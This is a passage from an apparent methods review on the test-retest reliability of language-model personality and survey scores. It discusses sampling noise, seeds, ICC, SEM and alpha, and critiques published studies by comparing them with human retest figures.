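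The shift barely changes the expected score of the near-tied item. At a temperature of 1, the model would answer 4 about half the time, with an SD of 0.5, both before and after the shift. Numerical noise therefore adds little to the sampling noise at ordinary temperatures. It can determine the answer by itself only at temperature zero.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) tested how common near ties are by sending 20,000 very short prompts to each of nine open models, three times each at temperature zero. Depending on the model, between 105 and 1,182 of the prompts (0.5% to 6%) produced more than one first token. They also found at least one such prompt for about three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's version of one model). A prompt whose first token varied on one model was hardly more likely than any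 other to vary on a different model, so a general list of unstable questionnaire items is probably not possible.

If Khatri's rate of 2.1% applied to a 60-item inventory, two runs at different batch sizes would differ on about 1.3 items on average. A one-point change on one item barely moves a twelve-item scale score. This estimate is rough because Khatri's models were continuing film reviews, text messages and trivia questions, not picking a number from a scale. But it suggests numerical noise has little effect on scale scores when the model replies with a single digit in a fresh conversation.

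Reasoning makes the problem worse because every token is another chance for a near tie. If each token had a one in 1,000 chance of flipping, a one-token answer would change 0.1% of the time, while a 1,000-token reasoning text would have at least one flip 63% of the time. In the earlier example of greedy decoding, reasoning that began with "I" led to the answer 2 and reasoning that began with "As" led to 4. If those two words were nearly tied, a rounding error that swapped them would move the answer by two points.

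When the model replies with a single digit and no reasoning, researchers can use log-probabilities to find items whose answers might change between runs. Fu and colleagues suggest estimating how susceptible a model is to this variation from the token probabilities of a single run instead of repeating it many times. A researcher could send each item once and mark those whose top two answers have probabilities within a few percentage points of each other. This works only where the service returns log-probabilities. In their 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter did so.

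### What a seed parameter promises

At a temperature of zero there is no draw for a seed to control, so it cannot stop a near tie from flipping.

At higher temperatures, fixing the seed reduces this variability but does not eliminate it. In the near-tied item, suppose a random number between 0 and 0.49 gives the answer 3, and one between 0.49 and 1 gives the answer 4. If rounding moves the boundary to 0.51, the answer changes only for the 2% of seeds whose random number lies between 0.49 and 0.51. These small risks add up over the many tokens of a long reasoning text.

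Providers therefore promise only approximate repeatability. OpenAI's developer guide, *Advanced usage*, says that users can get "(mostly) deterministic" outputs by setting a seed and keeping every other setting the same. Each reply also includes a system fingerprint, a code that OpenAI describes as an identifier for the current combination of model weights, infrastructure and other configuration. If the fingerprint differs between two runs, something other than chance may have changed, but the batch may differ even when the fingerprint matches. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when both the seed and the fingerprint match, and that requests allowing longer replies will generally be less repeatable.

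### What identical answers show

A few matching answers at temperature zero are weak evidence that the answers will always match. In the Feynman test, 8 of 1,000 texts had the less common wording at the first point where the texts differed. Ten repeats would have missed that wording 92% of the time. Repeats sent within the same minute may also run under similar server traffic, and so agree more than repeats sent on different days.

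If a researcher uses batch-invariant software at temperature zero and gets the same answers in all 100 runs, the run-to-run SD is zero. That result reflects the software, which repeats the same calculation on the same input and picks the same token. The SD would be zero for an item on which the model puts 99% on "4", and also for one on which it puts 51% on "4" and 49% on "2". At a temperature of 1, the first item would get a 4 almost every time, while the second would get a 2 in nearly half of all runs. Hydari and Iqbal advise reading "temperature zero" as meaning only that deliberate sampling is turned off. A hundred identical answers at that setting don't show how much the model's answers vary when people use it with sampling on.

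## Which parts of human test-retest theory carry over to a model?

Human test-retest reliability depends on differences between respondents, which a single model doesn't provide. Researchers who want to calculate a coefficient for one model therefore need another source of variation.

Researchers choose the object of measurement, which is the kind of thing whose differences a reliability coefficient describes. In human studies, it is almost always people. In language-model studies, researchers have used questionnaire items, a group of models, or characters that a model plays, and a coefficient of .90 means something different in each case.

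### How the comparison group affects the coefficient

The usual coefficient is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variance that lies between the objects and not between repetitions:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

Here $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the objects' expected scores, and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of one object's scores over repeated runs. If the objects are models, $\sigma_w$ is the run-to-run SD. The table shows invented cases.

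| Models compared | SD between models | Run-to-run SD | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A varied group | 0.5 | 0.1 | .96 |
| A group of similar models | 0.1 | 0.1 | .50 |
| Several copies of one model | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| One model that never changes its answers | 0 | 0 | 0/0, undefined |

The models in the first three rows are equally steady, but the ICC falls from .96 to 0 because they differ less from one another. A researcher could raise a coefficient of .50 just by adding a few unusual models to the sample. The model in the last row repeats itself perfectly and has no ICC, a problem that also occurs in real data.

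The standard error of measurement (SEM) avoids this difficulty. It expresses the error in scale points:

$$\text{SEM} = s_X\sqrt{1 - \text{reliability}}$$

where $s_X$ is the standard deviation of the observed scores in the group. In the varied group, $s_X$ is 0.51 and the reliability is .96, which gives an SEM of 0.1. In the similar group, $s_X$ is 0.14 and the reliability is .50, which also gives 0.1. The spread of the group has cancelled out.

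Psychologists usually have only two scores per person, too few to estimate each person's error separately, so they calculate one SEM for the whole group. A model can take the test 30 times, and the SD across those runs is its own SEM. Separate SEMs are useful because some models answer more consistently than others. In Sakai and colleagues' results, the SDs for Conscientiousness were 0.32 for GPT-4o and 0.16 for GPT-5. A pooled SEM would be about 0.25, which is too low for GPT-4o and too high for GPT-5.

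A consistency ICC ignores any shift that affects all objects equally, while an absolute-agreement ICC counts it as error. If three models score 2, 3 and 4 in one run and 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 in the next, the consistency ICC is 1 and the absolute-agreement ICC is .89. When unchanged models answer in fresh conversations, the run number is an arbitrary label, so there is no reason to expect every model to score higher in one run than in another. A clear gap between the two ICCs therefore suggests that something changed between runs, such as the wording of the prompt.

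### Items within one model

A researcher with only one model can still compute an ICC by treating the items as the objects. Shao and colleagues did this for each of their nine models in each of two languages, using a consistency ICC over five runs:

$$\text{ICC}(3,1) = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R + (k-1)\,MS_E}$$

Here $k$ is the number of runs, $MS_R$ is $k$ times the variance of the items' average answers, and $MS_E$ is the variance left over after removing the item and run averages. A high value means the model gives its high answers to the same items in every run. Most of the models had high values. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini were among the most consistent, and Kimi-K2 had a lower value but was still fairly consistent.

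The calculation included only items with a valid answer in all five runs. DeepSeek-V3.2 left 38% of its items unanswered even after retries, so on average its coefficients cover at most 62% of the questionnaire. If a model answers less consistently on items it sometimes declines to answer, leaving them out makes its answers look more repeatable than they are.

An item-level ICC also depends on whether the reverse-worded items are reverse-scored, a choice unrelated to the model. Suppose a model's expected answer on a 1–5 scale is 4.5 for every forward-worded Extraversion item and 1.5 for every reverse-worded one, with equal numbers of each and an SD of 0.5 across runs for each item. The raw answers have a between-item variance of 2.25 and an error variance of 0.25, so the ICC is .90. After reverse-scoring, every item has an expected answer of 4.5, so there is no between-item variance and the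 ICC is 0. Because the same answers can give such different results, a paper that reports an item-level ICC needs to state whether it used raw or reverse-scored answers. Differences in answer scales can also affect the ICC. The seven questionnaires in Shao and colleagues' battery use ranges from 1–5 to 0–10, and mixing such ranges without rescaling would add between-item variance that comes only from the format.

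A model's item-level ICC should be compared with a median human correlation of .66. Henry and colleagues obtained this figure by giving participants a 100-item inventory twice and correlating each person's first set of answers with their second. The better-known .88 from the same study describes how well trait scores preserved differences between people, whereas an item-level ICC describes how well a model's answers preserve differences between items.

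### A set of models

If the objects being measured are models, the coefficient describes how well one run preserves the differences between them. This design is the closest match to the human one, with models in place of people. Contreras found cross-run correlations of at least .965 on all five scales of a questionnaire about chatbot behaviour. The 25 models came from 17 developers and ranged from small open models to large commercial ones.

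If .965 is the correlation between two single runs, the run-to-run SD is about 19% of the SD of the models' scores, which is small for ranking such a varied group. But the same error would give a reliability of only about .52 among models whose expected scores are a fifth as spread out, and a researcher choosing between three versions of the same product is closer to that situation.

As with people, scores based on many items are more repeatable than single answers. Plisiecki and colleagues gave 50 models a set of questionnaires in which three items appeared twice with identical prompts. The two answers matched exactly in 70.5% of cases and correlated at .55. Another 35 items appeared in two different questionnaires with the same answer scale. When Plisiecki and colleagues averaged each model's answers over these items, the two averages correlated at .915 across the models. The 35 items don't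 form a scale for any one trait, though, so this correlation shows only that a broad average is repeatable.

The number of models limits how precisely such a coefficient can be estimated. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models on four safety benchmarks with four scaffolds (the software built around a model to run it). Its analysis of five models gave a generalizability coefficient of .251. This coefficient extends the ICC to designs with several sources of variation, here the scaffolds and benchmarks. The 95% confidence interval ran from .000 to .879, which is consistent with both useless and very good measurement. Estimating how much models differ in general would have required more models, since more runs would only have reduced the noise in each model's score.

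The object of measurement can also be a model's whole profile. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, measured preferences over 15 outcomes, including shutdown and loss of memory between conversations. Eight models answered five types of prompt five times each, but three gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. The generalizability coefficient was .348, and Hung estimates that reaching .80 would take about 38 types of prompt.

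This low figure measures agreement between different types of prompt, which is closer to parallel-forms reliability. A model could repeat itself perfectly on each type and still have a low coefficient. The choice of object also limits what the study could detect. Hung standardised the scores separately for each combination of model and prompt type, which sets every average over the 15 outcomes to zero. The data can therefore show differences in how the models order and space the outcomes, but not whether one model is more accepting of all 15 than another.

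One result from human theory carries over unchanged. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that the correlation between a test and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. With a reliability of .40, the ceiling is .63 even if the other measure is perfect. The reliability must be estimated across the same kind of objects as the correlation. For example, a study that relates questionnaire scores to behaviour across 25 models needs the reliability of differences between those models, not an item-level ICC.

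Averaging over repeated runs is easier with a model than with people. If a single run has reliability $r$, the mean of $k$ independent runs has reliability $kr/[1+(k-1)r]$. With a single-run reliability of .40, averaging ten runs raises reliability to .87 and the maximum possible correlation with another measure from .63 to .93.

### Populations made from prompts

Researchers can also create a population by telling one model to play many characters. In the best-known example, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues tested 18 models. They told each model to answer in keeping with one of 50 short self-descriptions, such as that of an animal-shelter worker whose favourite food is mushroom ravioli. Combining the descriptions with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options produced 1,250 simulated respondents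 per model. The respondents took a 300-item personality inventory, a 44-item one and 11 related tests.

The coefficients that Serapio-García and colleagues report as reliability are Cronbach's alpha and two relatives of it. All three measure internal consistency. For a scale of $n$ items, alpha is

$$\alpha = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(X_i)}{\mathrm{Var}\left(\sum_i X_i\right)}\right)$$

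where $X_i$ is the answer to item $i$ and the variances are taken over respondents. Alpha is high when the items rise and fall together, because the variance of the total is then much larger than the sum of the item variances.

The formula shows why the simulated respondents were necessary. Suppose a researcher instead runs one model 1,000 times without a persona, asks each item in a separate conversation, and treats each run as a respondent. The answers vary independently, so the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is about zero, even if the model's average answers consistently describe an extravert.

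With personas, the reliability coefficients for Flan-PaLM 62B, a Google model trained to follow instructions, averaged in the middle to high .90s. For PaLM 62B, a version without that training, alpha ranged from −.55 to .67. This is good evidence that instruction training helped the model express a description coherently across many items. The study did not retest the respondents, so it provides no evidence about repeatability.

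A retest would have been uninformative because Serapio-García and colleagues took the answer option with the highest log-probability rather than sampling. A second run would have given the same answers apart from rounding effects. Even PaLM 62B would probably have had a retest correlation close to 1, despite its poor alpha.

Counting 1,250 respondents is also a problem because they come from only 50 self-descriptions, each used in 25 formats. In a human study, a change in scores caused by a new answer format would count as an effect of the test, but here it counts as a difference between respondents. If one format makes the model choose higher numbers throughout, it raises scores on all the forward-worded items together, which can raise alpha. Reverse-worded items counteract this, so the size of the effect depends on how many of them a scale has.

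*Elder-Sim* (2026), which describes a platform for simulating elderly people, uses a retest coefficient for its personas. It applies the usual labels for an absolute-agreement ICC, which are excellent for at least .90, good for .75 to .89 and moderate for .50 to .74. These labels are hard to interpret when the researcher writes the characters and so decides how much they differ. With a run-to-run SD of 0.3, characters whose expected scores have an SD of 0.4 give a moderate ICC of .64. More extreme characters with an SD of 1.0 would give an excellent ICC of .92, even though the run-to-run SD is the same. In both cases the coefficient measures how well the model reproduces differences between its assigned characters. It provides little information about the score the model gets without a persona.

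### The retest interval, memory, mood and real change

Psychologists disagree about how long to wait before giving a person the same questionnaire again. Henry and colleagues chose about two weeks, while an older recommendation was one to two months, and they concede that it may be impossible to find the exact interval that separates unreliability from true change.

A fixed model doesn't remember its earlier answers when each run is a fresh conversation, so researchers can measure run-to-run variation separately from change over time. Fifty runs within an hour show how much the score varies between runs. Another fifty a month later show whether the average has moved, which would point to a change in the model or the serving system. A correlation between two human sittings combines both kinds of variation.

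A model in a fresh conversation has no practice from earlier runs. Henry and colleagues' human participants took a median of 11 minutes 33 seconds the first time and 10 minutes 44 seconds the second, perhaps because the test was already slightly familiar. A model may also be familiar with a questionnaire, because published inventories may be in its training data. Contreras mentions researchers who paraphrase the items for this reason. This familiarity is the same in every run, so it does not make one run depend on another, but it could make all the runs agree for reasons unrelated to personality.

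Mood and tiredness are standard examples of human measurement error. For models, Lin replaces them with random sampling, rounding in the serving system and unannounced model updates. A passing state such as stress exists for a model only if the context contains text about it. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found little variation between repeated tests under neutral conditions, but scores changed when the prompt described situations such as losing a job or being in a bar. With AutoGen, a framework for building agents, Conscientiousness fell by nearly 20 points in several locations, on a scale with a maximum of 60.

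A bad mood counts as error in a human study because the researcher neither chose it nor knows about it. A sentence about unemployment in a model's prompt stays the same in every run unless someone changes it. It would be a source of error only in a study that sampled many contexts and measured how well a score generalises across them.

The closest thing to a mood in an unchanged model is an unusual start to a run. When all the items share one conversation, a few high answers at the beginning can raise the later ones, and the effect disappears in the next run. Henry and colleagues point out that temporary states may inflate internal consistency in people because they affect many items at one sitting, and an unusual start can inflate the internal consistency of a model's answers in the same way.

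The remaining complication in human retesting is that people can really change between tests. *Personality Stability and Change*, a meta-analysis of studies that followed people over time, starts from earlier evidence that traits are both stable and changeable throughout life. A model snapshot does not develop in this way because its parameters stay fixed, but the score can still change if the provider replaces the model behind an alias. Lin lists such silent updates among the things that affect a retest. In classical terms, though, an update can change the true score itself, while sampling noise scatters scores around it. Silent updates therefore seem to fit better in Lin's separate category of "parameter and version stability", which has no parallel in classical psychometrics.

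### The respondent whose memory is wiped

Classical test theory defines the true score as the average over endless repetitions of a test, which nobody can carry out on a person. In their 1968 textbook, the psychometricians Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick dealt with this by borrowing a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer asks Mr Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, erases his memory of the question, and asks again, many times over. Mr Brown is undecided, so he sometimes says yes and sometimes no, and his true score is the proportion of times he says yes.

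Lord and Novick called the distribution of these imagined answers a propensity distribution. A propensity is an object's tendency in a particular set-up, such as a coin's tendency to land heads when tossed. This concept lets the theory assign probabilities to one person's answers on a single occasion, even if that person never takes the test again.

Lord and Novick had no real series of repeated measurements, so they defined the true score as the average of imagined ones. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom argues that this is a weak foundation, because errors then average zero by definition and no data could show otherwise. Astronomers who measured a planet's position many times could also assume that their errors would average out, but their assumption might turn out to be wrong.

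Borsboom also asks what is supposed to differ between Mr Brown's repetitions. If nothing differs, the randomness must come from inside Mr Brown, which is mysterious. If everything may differ, he could be under water or have become someone else in some of them. If only some things differ, such as headaches and noise outside, the researcher has decided in advance what counts as error, and the definition is circular.

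Researchers can actually repeat the test on a language model. With sampling on, 1,000 fresh conversations give 1,000 practically independent answers from the same model. Borsboom's first option is also no longer mysterious, because sampling makes the answers random even when nothing in the situation differs. Where a provider returns log-probabilities, researchers can also compare the propensity with the long-run average, as Contreras did.

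A model's expected score is a real quantity that researchers can estimate as precisely as they like, and it is better defined than any person's true score. But it belongs to one combination of model version, wording, answer format and sampling settings. Changing the temperature, for example, usually changes the expected score, and neither score is more "true" than the other. Researchers still have to decide whether a change of wording counts as error or as a different test, so Borsboom's charge of circularity still applies to any score meant to hold across prompts.

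An expected score also need not measure a trait. Borsboom gives the example of a deliberately silly test that combines a wish to be a military leader, a piece of arithmetic and being over six feet tall, then multiplies the result by the number of letters in the person's name. Everyone has a true score on this test, and it would probably be highly reliable. Similarly, a model asked to pick a number from 1 to 5, with no statement to rate, has an expected score. A thousand runs would estimate that score closely, but it would not measure Extraversion.

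Even a valid test can have a true score that differs from the fact it measures. In another of Borsboom's examples, a diagnostic test detects Alzheimer's disease in 80% of the patients who have it. If a positive result counts as 1 and a negative result as 0, a patient with the disease has a true score of 0.80, even though the correct value is 1. Averaging more test results would bring the estimate closer to 0.80, not to 1. Similarly, running a questionnaire more times reduces sampling noise but not any bias from its wording.

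### How repeatable people's scores are

The human figures below are correlations across people between scores from two sittings. Henry and colleagues studied HEXACO, a six-trait inventory, and also collected most of the earlier HEXACO results. The figures for the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) come from *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories*, which tested a Chinese version over five to six weeks and cites other studies for comparison.

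| Measure | Interval | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Single personality items | 1 day to 4 weeks | medians from .70 down to .63 |
| HEXACO-100, four-item scales | 13 days | .81 (median) |
| HEXACO-100, trait scores | 13 days | .88 (median) |
| BFI-44 | 2 weeks | .76 to .83 |
| BFI-44, Chinese version | 5–6 weeks | .69 to .77 |
| BFI-44, English version | 3 months | usually .80 to .90 |
| HEXACO, 200 items, trait scores | 7 months | .85 (mean) |
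| HEXACO-100, three of the six traits | 2 years | .74 to .80 |

The number of items affects retest correlations more than a few extra weeks do. Single items correlate at about .70 after one day, while trait scores from a 200-item inventory correlate at .85 after seven months. The BFI-44 correlations are higher after three months than after five to six weeks, probably because the samples and translations differ. Averages over 848 published coefficients range from .69 for Agreeableness to .76 for Extraversion, somewhat lower than most of the figures in the table.

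Contreras's cross-run correlations of .965 or more are higher than all of these, but the 25 models may differ more from one another, relative to their error, than people do, so the correlations do not show that models are steadier than people. The SEM allows a fairer comparison if the scales have the same range. The human comparison data for the Big Five Inventory-2 have an SD of 0.80 for Extraversion. If the retest correlation is .77, the highest BFI-44 figure for five to six weeks, the SEM is about 0.38 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

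For GPT-5, Sakai and colleagues found a run-to-run SD of 0.37 on the same trait, almost exactly the same as the human figure. The comparison is rough, because the human SD and the retest correlation come from different versions of the inventory. The human figure also includes several weeks of changing moods and perhaps some real change, while GPT-5 varied about as much without either.

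## How repeatable are scores from fresh conversations?

Studies that repeat a questionnaire in separate runs have reported reliability coefficients from zero to 1.00. Much of this range comes from differences in what each study compared and how many answers went into each score, though some models also answer more consistently than others.

### Items within one model

Bodroža and colleagues were among the first to apply a standard psychometric coefficient to a model's repeated answers. They tested GPT-3 on 9 and 14 December 2022 and six other models on 24 and 29 June 2024. All seven models are now old, so the study matters mainly for its method and the conclusion in its title that models show limited temporal stability.

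The battery had 21 scales, which covered the Big Five, the six HEXACO traits, altruism, "dark" traits such as Machiavellianism, self-consciousness, self-presentation and political orientation. Bodroža and colleagues calculated an ICC separately for each model and scale, treating the scale's items as the objects of measurement. They accepted a scale as stable if its ICC was at least .50 and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. This ICC describes the average of the two occasions, which is more repeatable than either occasion alone, so a value of .50 corresponds to .33 for a single occasion.

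| Model | Scales meeting the criterion (of 21) | Big Five scales meeting it (of 5) | Mean change in Big Five scores (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 17 | 5 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 5 | 0.22 |
| GPT-3.5 | 14 | 5 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3 | 11 | 4 | 0.28 |
| Mixtral | 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Gemini | 5 | 2 | 0.47 |

The last column is based on the standard deviations that Bodroža and colleagues report for the two occasions. They count 16 scales for GPT-4o, but only 15 in their table of coefficients meet both conditions.

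GPT-4 met the ICC criterion on none of the Big Five scales and GPT-3.5 met it on all five, yet GPT-4's scale scores changed no more than GPT-3.5's. The ICC here measures whether the same items get high answers each time. GPT-4 gave high answers to different items on the second occasion, but its scale scores hardly changed.

In contrast, Gemini's ICC for Conscientiousness was .95, which counts as excellent, but its score changed by 0.75 points, almost a full standard deviation in the human comparison data. If the ICC describes raw answers, this can happen when a model agrees more strongly with the forward-worded items and disagrees more strongly with the reverse-worded ones. The items stay in the same order and the average raw answer barely changes, but the scale score rises.

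GPT-4's private self-consciousness scale also met the criterion, with an ICC of .88. A reader who relied on that figure would not expect the eight-point gap between the model's scores, which were 3 on one occasion and 11 on the other, out of a possible 27. Bodroža and colleagues averaged the two and reported that GPT-4 scores lower than people. That conclusion holds for either score, because both are more than one standard deviation below the human mean.

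The change in the score itself is therefore a better guide to whether a model will get the same Extraversion score next week. It is still a rough guide in this study, because two occasions give only one difference per scale.

### Identical answers and coefficients of zero

Some of the lowest coefficients in the study belong to answers that hardly changed. The easiest way to see why is through weighted kappa, a second coefficient that Bodroža and colleagues report:

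$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the two sets of answers, and $D_e$ is the disagreement we would expect if one set were shuffled among the items. Larger gaps between answers count more.

Mixtral answered 0 to all seven public self-consciousness items on both occasions. Both the observed disagreement and the disagreement expected from shuffling its answers were therefore zero, which makes kappa 0/0. The table lists this as "NA", as it does for GPT-3 on the same scale and Mixtral on altruism. The models repeated their answers perfectly in all three cases, but none of these counts towards their totals.

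If only one of the two sets is constant, shuffling it does not change the disagreement, so $D_o$ equals $D_e$ and kappa is zero no matter how much the answers changed. The ICC is also zero, because answers that do not vary on one occasion cannot covary with answers on the other.

Llama 3's four altruism answers averaged 5.00 on one occasion and 4.75 on the other because one answer differed by one point. Both coefficients were about zero. On public self-consciousness, GPT-3.5 scored 13 and 14 out of a possible 21, and GPT-4 scored 0 and 13. The ICC was about zero for both models, with the same confidence interval of −4.82 to .83.

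The intervals are this wide because the scales have so few items. For Llama 3's altruism answers, the interval for the single-occasion ICC ran from −.88 to .88. If the single-occasion ICC is $r$, the ICC for the average of two occasions is $2r/(1+r)$. This falls steeply as $r$ approaches −1, so the lower limit for the average was −14.44.

Short scales can fail the criterion even when the answers agree well. GPT-4o's ICC for political orientation was .86, but the scale has only three items, so the interval ran from −4.57 to 1.00 and the scale failed. The honesty–humility scale, which has 16 items, passed with an ICC of only .70.

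These problems undermine part of the conclusion by Bodroža and colleagues, who name public self-consciousness and altruism as the scales with the least agreement. Altruism scores in fact agreed closely, with three models scoring the same on both occasions and none of the other four moving by more than half a point. Public self-consciousness failed the criterion in all seven models, even though two of them gave identical answers both times. Two of Llama 3's four failures were also on these scales, with changes of one point and two points in the total.

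The conclusion is better supported for GPT-4 and Gemini. Kappa was negative on seven of GPT-4's scales and four of Gemini's, so the two sets of answers agreed less than shuffled answers would. Gemini's public self-consciousness score differed by 14 points out of 21 between occasions.

Bodroža and colleagues' results give little support to their suggestion that models with fewer parameters may be more stable. By their description, Mixtral combines eight networks of 7 billion parameters each, which makes it smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. But Mixtral met the criterion on 10 scales, while Llama 3 met it on 17.

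Differences in set-up seem at least as likely an explanation. The researchers used OpenAI's Playground, Perplexity's test site and Google's own app, each with its default settings. They also told every model to pretend to be a human without saying which human, so a model may have invented a different person each time. They do not report whether they asked the items in a single conversation. If so, an invented person could have influenced all the answers in a run.

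Shao and colleagues, whose high item-level ICCs came up earlier, had better control over the set-up because they sent every item separately.

### Differences between models

Published coefficients can also be very high when the objects being measured are models. Contreras found cross-run correlations of at least .965 on all five scales, based on 258,097 answers from 25 models, 99.96% of them usable.

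Several features of the design favour a high figure. The models differed widely, and each item had its own conversation, so an unusual answer to one item could not influence the next. The scales have between 10 and 29 items, so random errors tend to cancel. Contreras also selected the 100 items from 240 candidates, using an analysis that kept items closely related to one of the five scales. An item that models answer mostly at random would rarely qualify. Contreras built the scales from runs 1 to 15, and their internal consistency was practically the same in runs 16 to 30, so the selection does not seem to result from chance patterns in the data.

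The .965 correlation is more impressive if fewer runs went into each of the correlated scores, but Contreras's main text does not specify how many did. If each score came from a single run, one run is enough to rank such a varied group of models. If each was an average of 15 runs, the formula for the effect of averaging implies a correlation of only about .65 between single runs. Either way, the 30-run averages that Contreras used for the study's main results would have a reliability of at least .98, so the uncertainty matters more to a researcher who plans to run the scales only once.

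Single answers are much less repeatable. In the neutral version of Plisiecki and colleagues' study, three items appeared twice with identical prompts, one from the Beck Anxiety Inventory and two from another anxiety questionnaire. The 50 models gave 139 usable pairs of answers out of a possible 150. Of these pairs, 70.5% matched exactly, but the correlation between the paired answers was only .55.

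The match rate sounds better than the correlation because many answers can match by chance. If 80% of models answer "not at all" to an anxiety item and the other 20% answer one point higher, two unrelated sets of such answers would match 68% of the time and have a correlation of zero. The observed correlation of .55 shows that the differences between models were partly repeatable. It is a little below the human median of .65 for single personality items over two weeks, but three anxiety items are too few for a general estimate.

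The correlation of .915 for the 35-item average is what one would expect from answers this noisy. If the standard deviation between models on a single item is one unit, and every item has a retest correlation of .55, then the noise has a standard deviation of 0.67 units in one answer and 0.11 in an average of 35. For the correlation to reach .915, the models' expected averages need a standard deviation of only about 0.37 units, which modest differences in the models' general tendency to choose higher or lower numbers would be enough to produce.

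Each of the 35 items came with the instructions of two different questionnaires, so the .915 figure comes from a slightly stricter test than an exact repeat. Plisiecki and colleagues point out that this figure is not a reliability estimate for their study's main score.

### Personas repeated word for word

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) ran the largest retest of simulated people in *Plausible but Not Valid*, a study of whether models can stand in for survey respondents. They used data from 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 items on attitudes to change, engagement at work and job performance. For the retest, they took the profiles of 30 of these employees and gave each model each profile 20 times. A profile lists facts such as age, education, sector and managerial role, and the employee's ratings of how much their organisation was changing and how relevant the changes were to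 them. The models answered all 68 items in one call, and every repeat was a new call with its own seed.

The ICC for the scale scores, averaged over scales, ranged from .52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to .93 for GPT-5.4 and three other models, with a median of .87. For comparison, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė use .78, pooled from published human retests. They write that 23 of 31 models reach this value, but their table lists 30 models, of which 22 do. They conclude that most models are at least as reliable as a person who retakes the survey.

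The numbers support a narrower claim, because the persona has an easier task than a person retaking the questionnaire. One profile describes a 46-year-old manager who rated the relevance of the changes at 9 out of 10, and the model receives this same profile in all 20 runs. A real manager who answers again some weeks later may have had a bad month or a new boss, and a different answer would then be accurate. Engagement at work and attitudes to change are expected to respond to such events, so part of the disagreement in human retests is real change.

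The answers to one item, "I don't like changes", suggest how a profile produces such steady answers. On average across the models, the 20 answers for one persona had a standard deviation of only 0.21 on a five-point scale. The personas' mean answers correlated at −.72 with the rating of personal relevance in the profile, compared with −.14 among the real employees. The models seem to have based their answers on that one line of the profile, which was the same every time. The personas' answers had an average correlation of only .05 with those of the employees they represented.

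The comparison is unfair to the models in one respect, because the personas differed less from one another than the 30 real people did. The personas' mean answers to this item had an average standard deviation (SD) of 0.55, compared with 0.83 for the people's answers. With a within-persona SD of 0.21, a spread of 0.55 gives an ICC of about .87, whereas a spread of 0.83 would have given .94. A profile also contains much less than a person knows about their own life, and the model has to improvise the rest, which gives its answers room to vary.

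A model can give steady answers and still have a low ICC. GPT-5.4-mini's ICC was .67, among the lowest in the study, yet it answered 2 to "I don't like changes" in 552 of 560 draws, whichever employee it was playing. Its average rank correlation between repeats, calculated across the 68 items, was .88, close to those of many models with much higher ICCs. When a model gives the same answer for almost every persona, there is little variance between personas, so even a small amount of noise makes up a large share of the total variance.

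Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used the retest to justify running each persona only once in their main study, which compared 37 models on samples of about 100 personas. A single run is reasonable for averages over many personas, since the mean answer to an item across the 30 retest personas differed by only 0.05 points on average between two repeats. It would be risky to draw conclusions about one persona from a single run, because nearly half the variance between personas' scores in a single run of DeepSeek 3.2 is noise.

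### Human correlations beside model variances

*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* tries to compare people and models directly. It concludes that models' scores vary significantly more than people's and lack the long-term stability of human personality. From this, it proposes a separate theory of "distributed" personality for language models.

The study's correlations for people cannot be compared directly with its run-to-run variances for models. A correlation depends on how much the people differ from one another, whereas a variance is in squared scale points and does not involve other respondents. For example, readers cannot tell from a human correlation of .80 and a model variance of 0.10 whether the people or the model had steadier scores.

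The human data could answer the question if the researchers calculated the variance within each person. For $N$ people with scores $x_{i1}$ and $x_{i2}$ on the two occasions, the average within-person variance is

$$s_w^2 = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_{i1}-x_{i2})^2$$

The within-person variance of human scores can be compared directly with the variance of a model's scores over runs, provided the people and the model took the same questionnaire. Suppose the human scores have a standard deviation of 0.80 on each occasion, the same mean both times and a correlation of .80. The within-person variance is then 0.64 × 0.20, or 0.13. A model with a variance of 0.10 would be slightly steadier than the average person in that group. This is hard to see from the original figures, because a correlation of .80 looks like good stability and a variance of 0.10 means little to most readers.

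The formula also accounts for changes that don't affect a correlation. If everyone scored 0.2 points higher the second time, the correlation would stay at .80, but the within-person variance would rise by 0.02.

Variances can be compared only when they come from the same questionnaire, because they depend on the scoring. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* uses both a five-point Big Five inventory and a version of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, in which respondents choose between two options on each of 93 items. Averaging answers on the first and counting choices on the second will produce much larger variances for the second, whoever takes the test.

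The study's conclusion may still be right for the models it tested, but supporting it requires a comparison in common units. In the previous section's rough comparison, GPT-5's scores varied about as much as those of people retested after several weeks.

### Why the published figures disagree

The same amount of noise can produce coefficients across most of the published range. In the invented cases below, every answer has a run-to-run SD of 0.6, and the answers within a run vary independently.

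| Objects compared | SD of their expected scores | Run-to-run SD of the score | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied models, one item | 0.66 | 0.60 | .55 |
| Varied models, 20-item scale | 0.50 | 0.13 | .93 |
| Similar models, 20-item scale | 0.10 | 0.13 | .36 |
| Items of one model, with very different answers | 1.50 | 0.60 | .86 |
| Items of one model, with similar answers | 0.20 | 0.60 | .10 |

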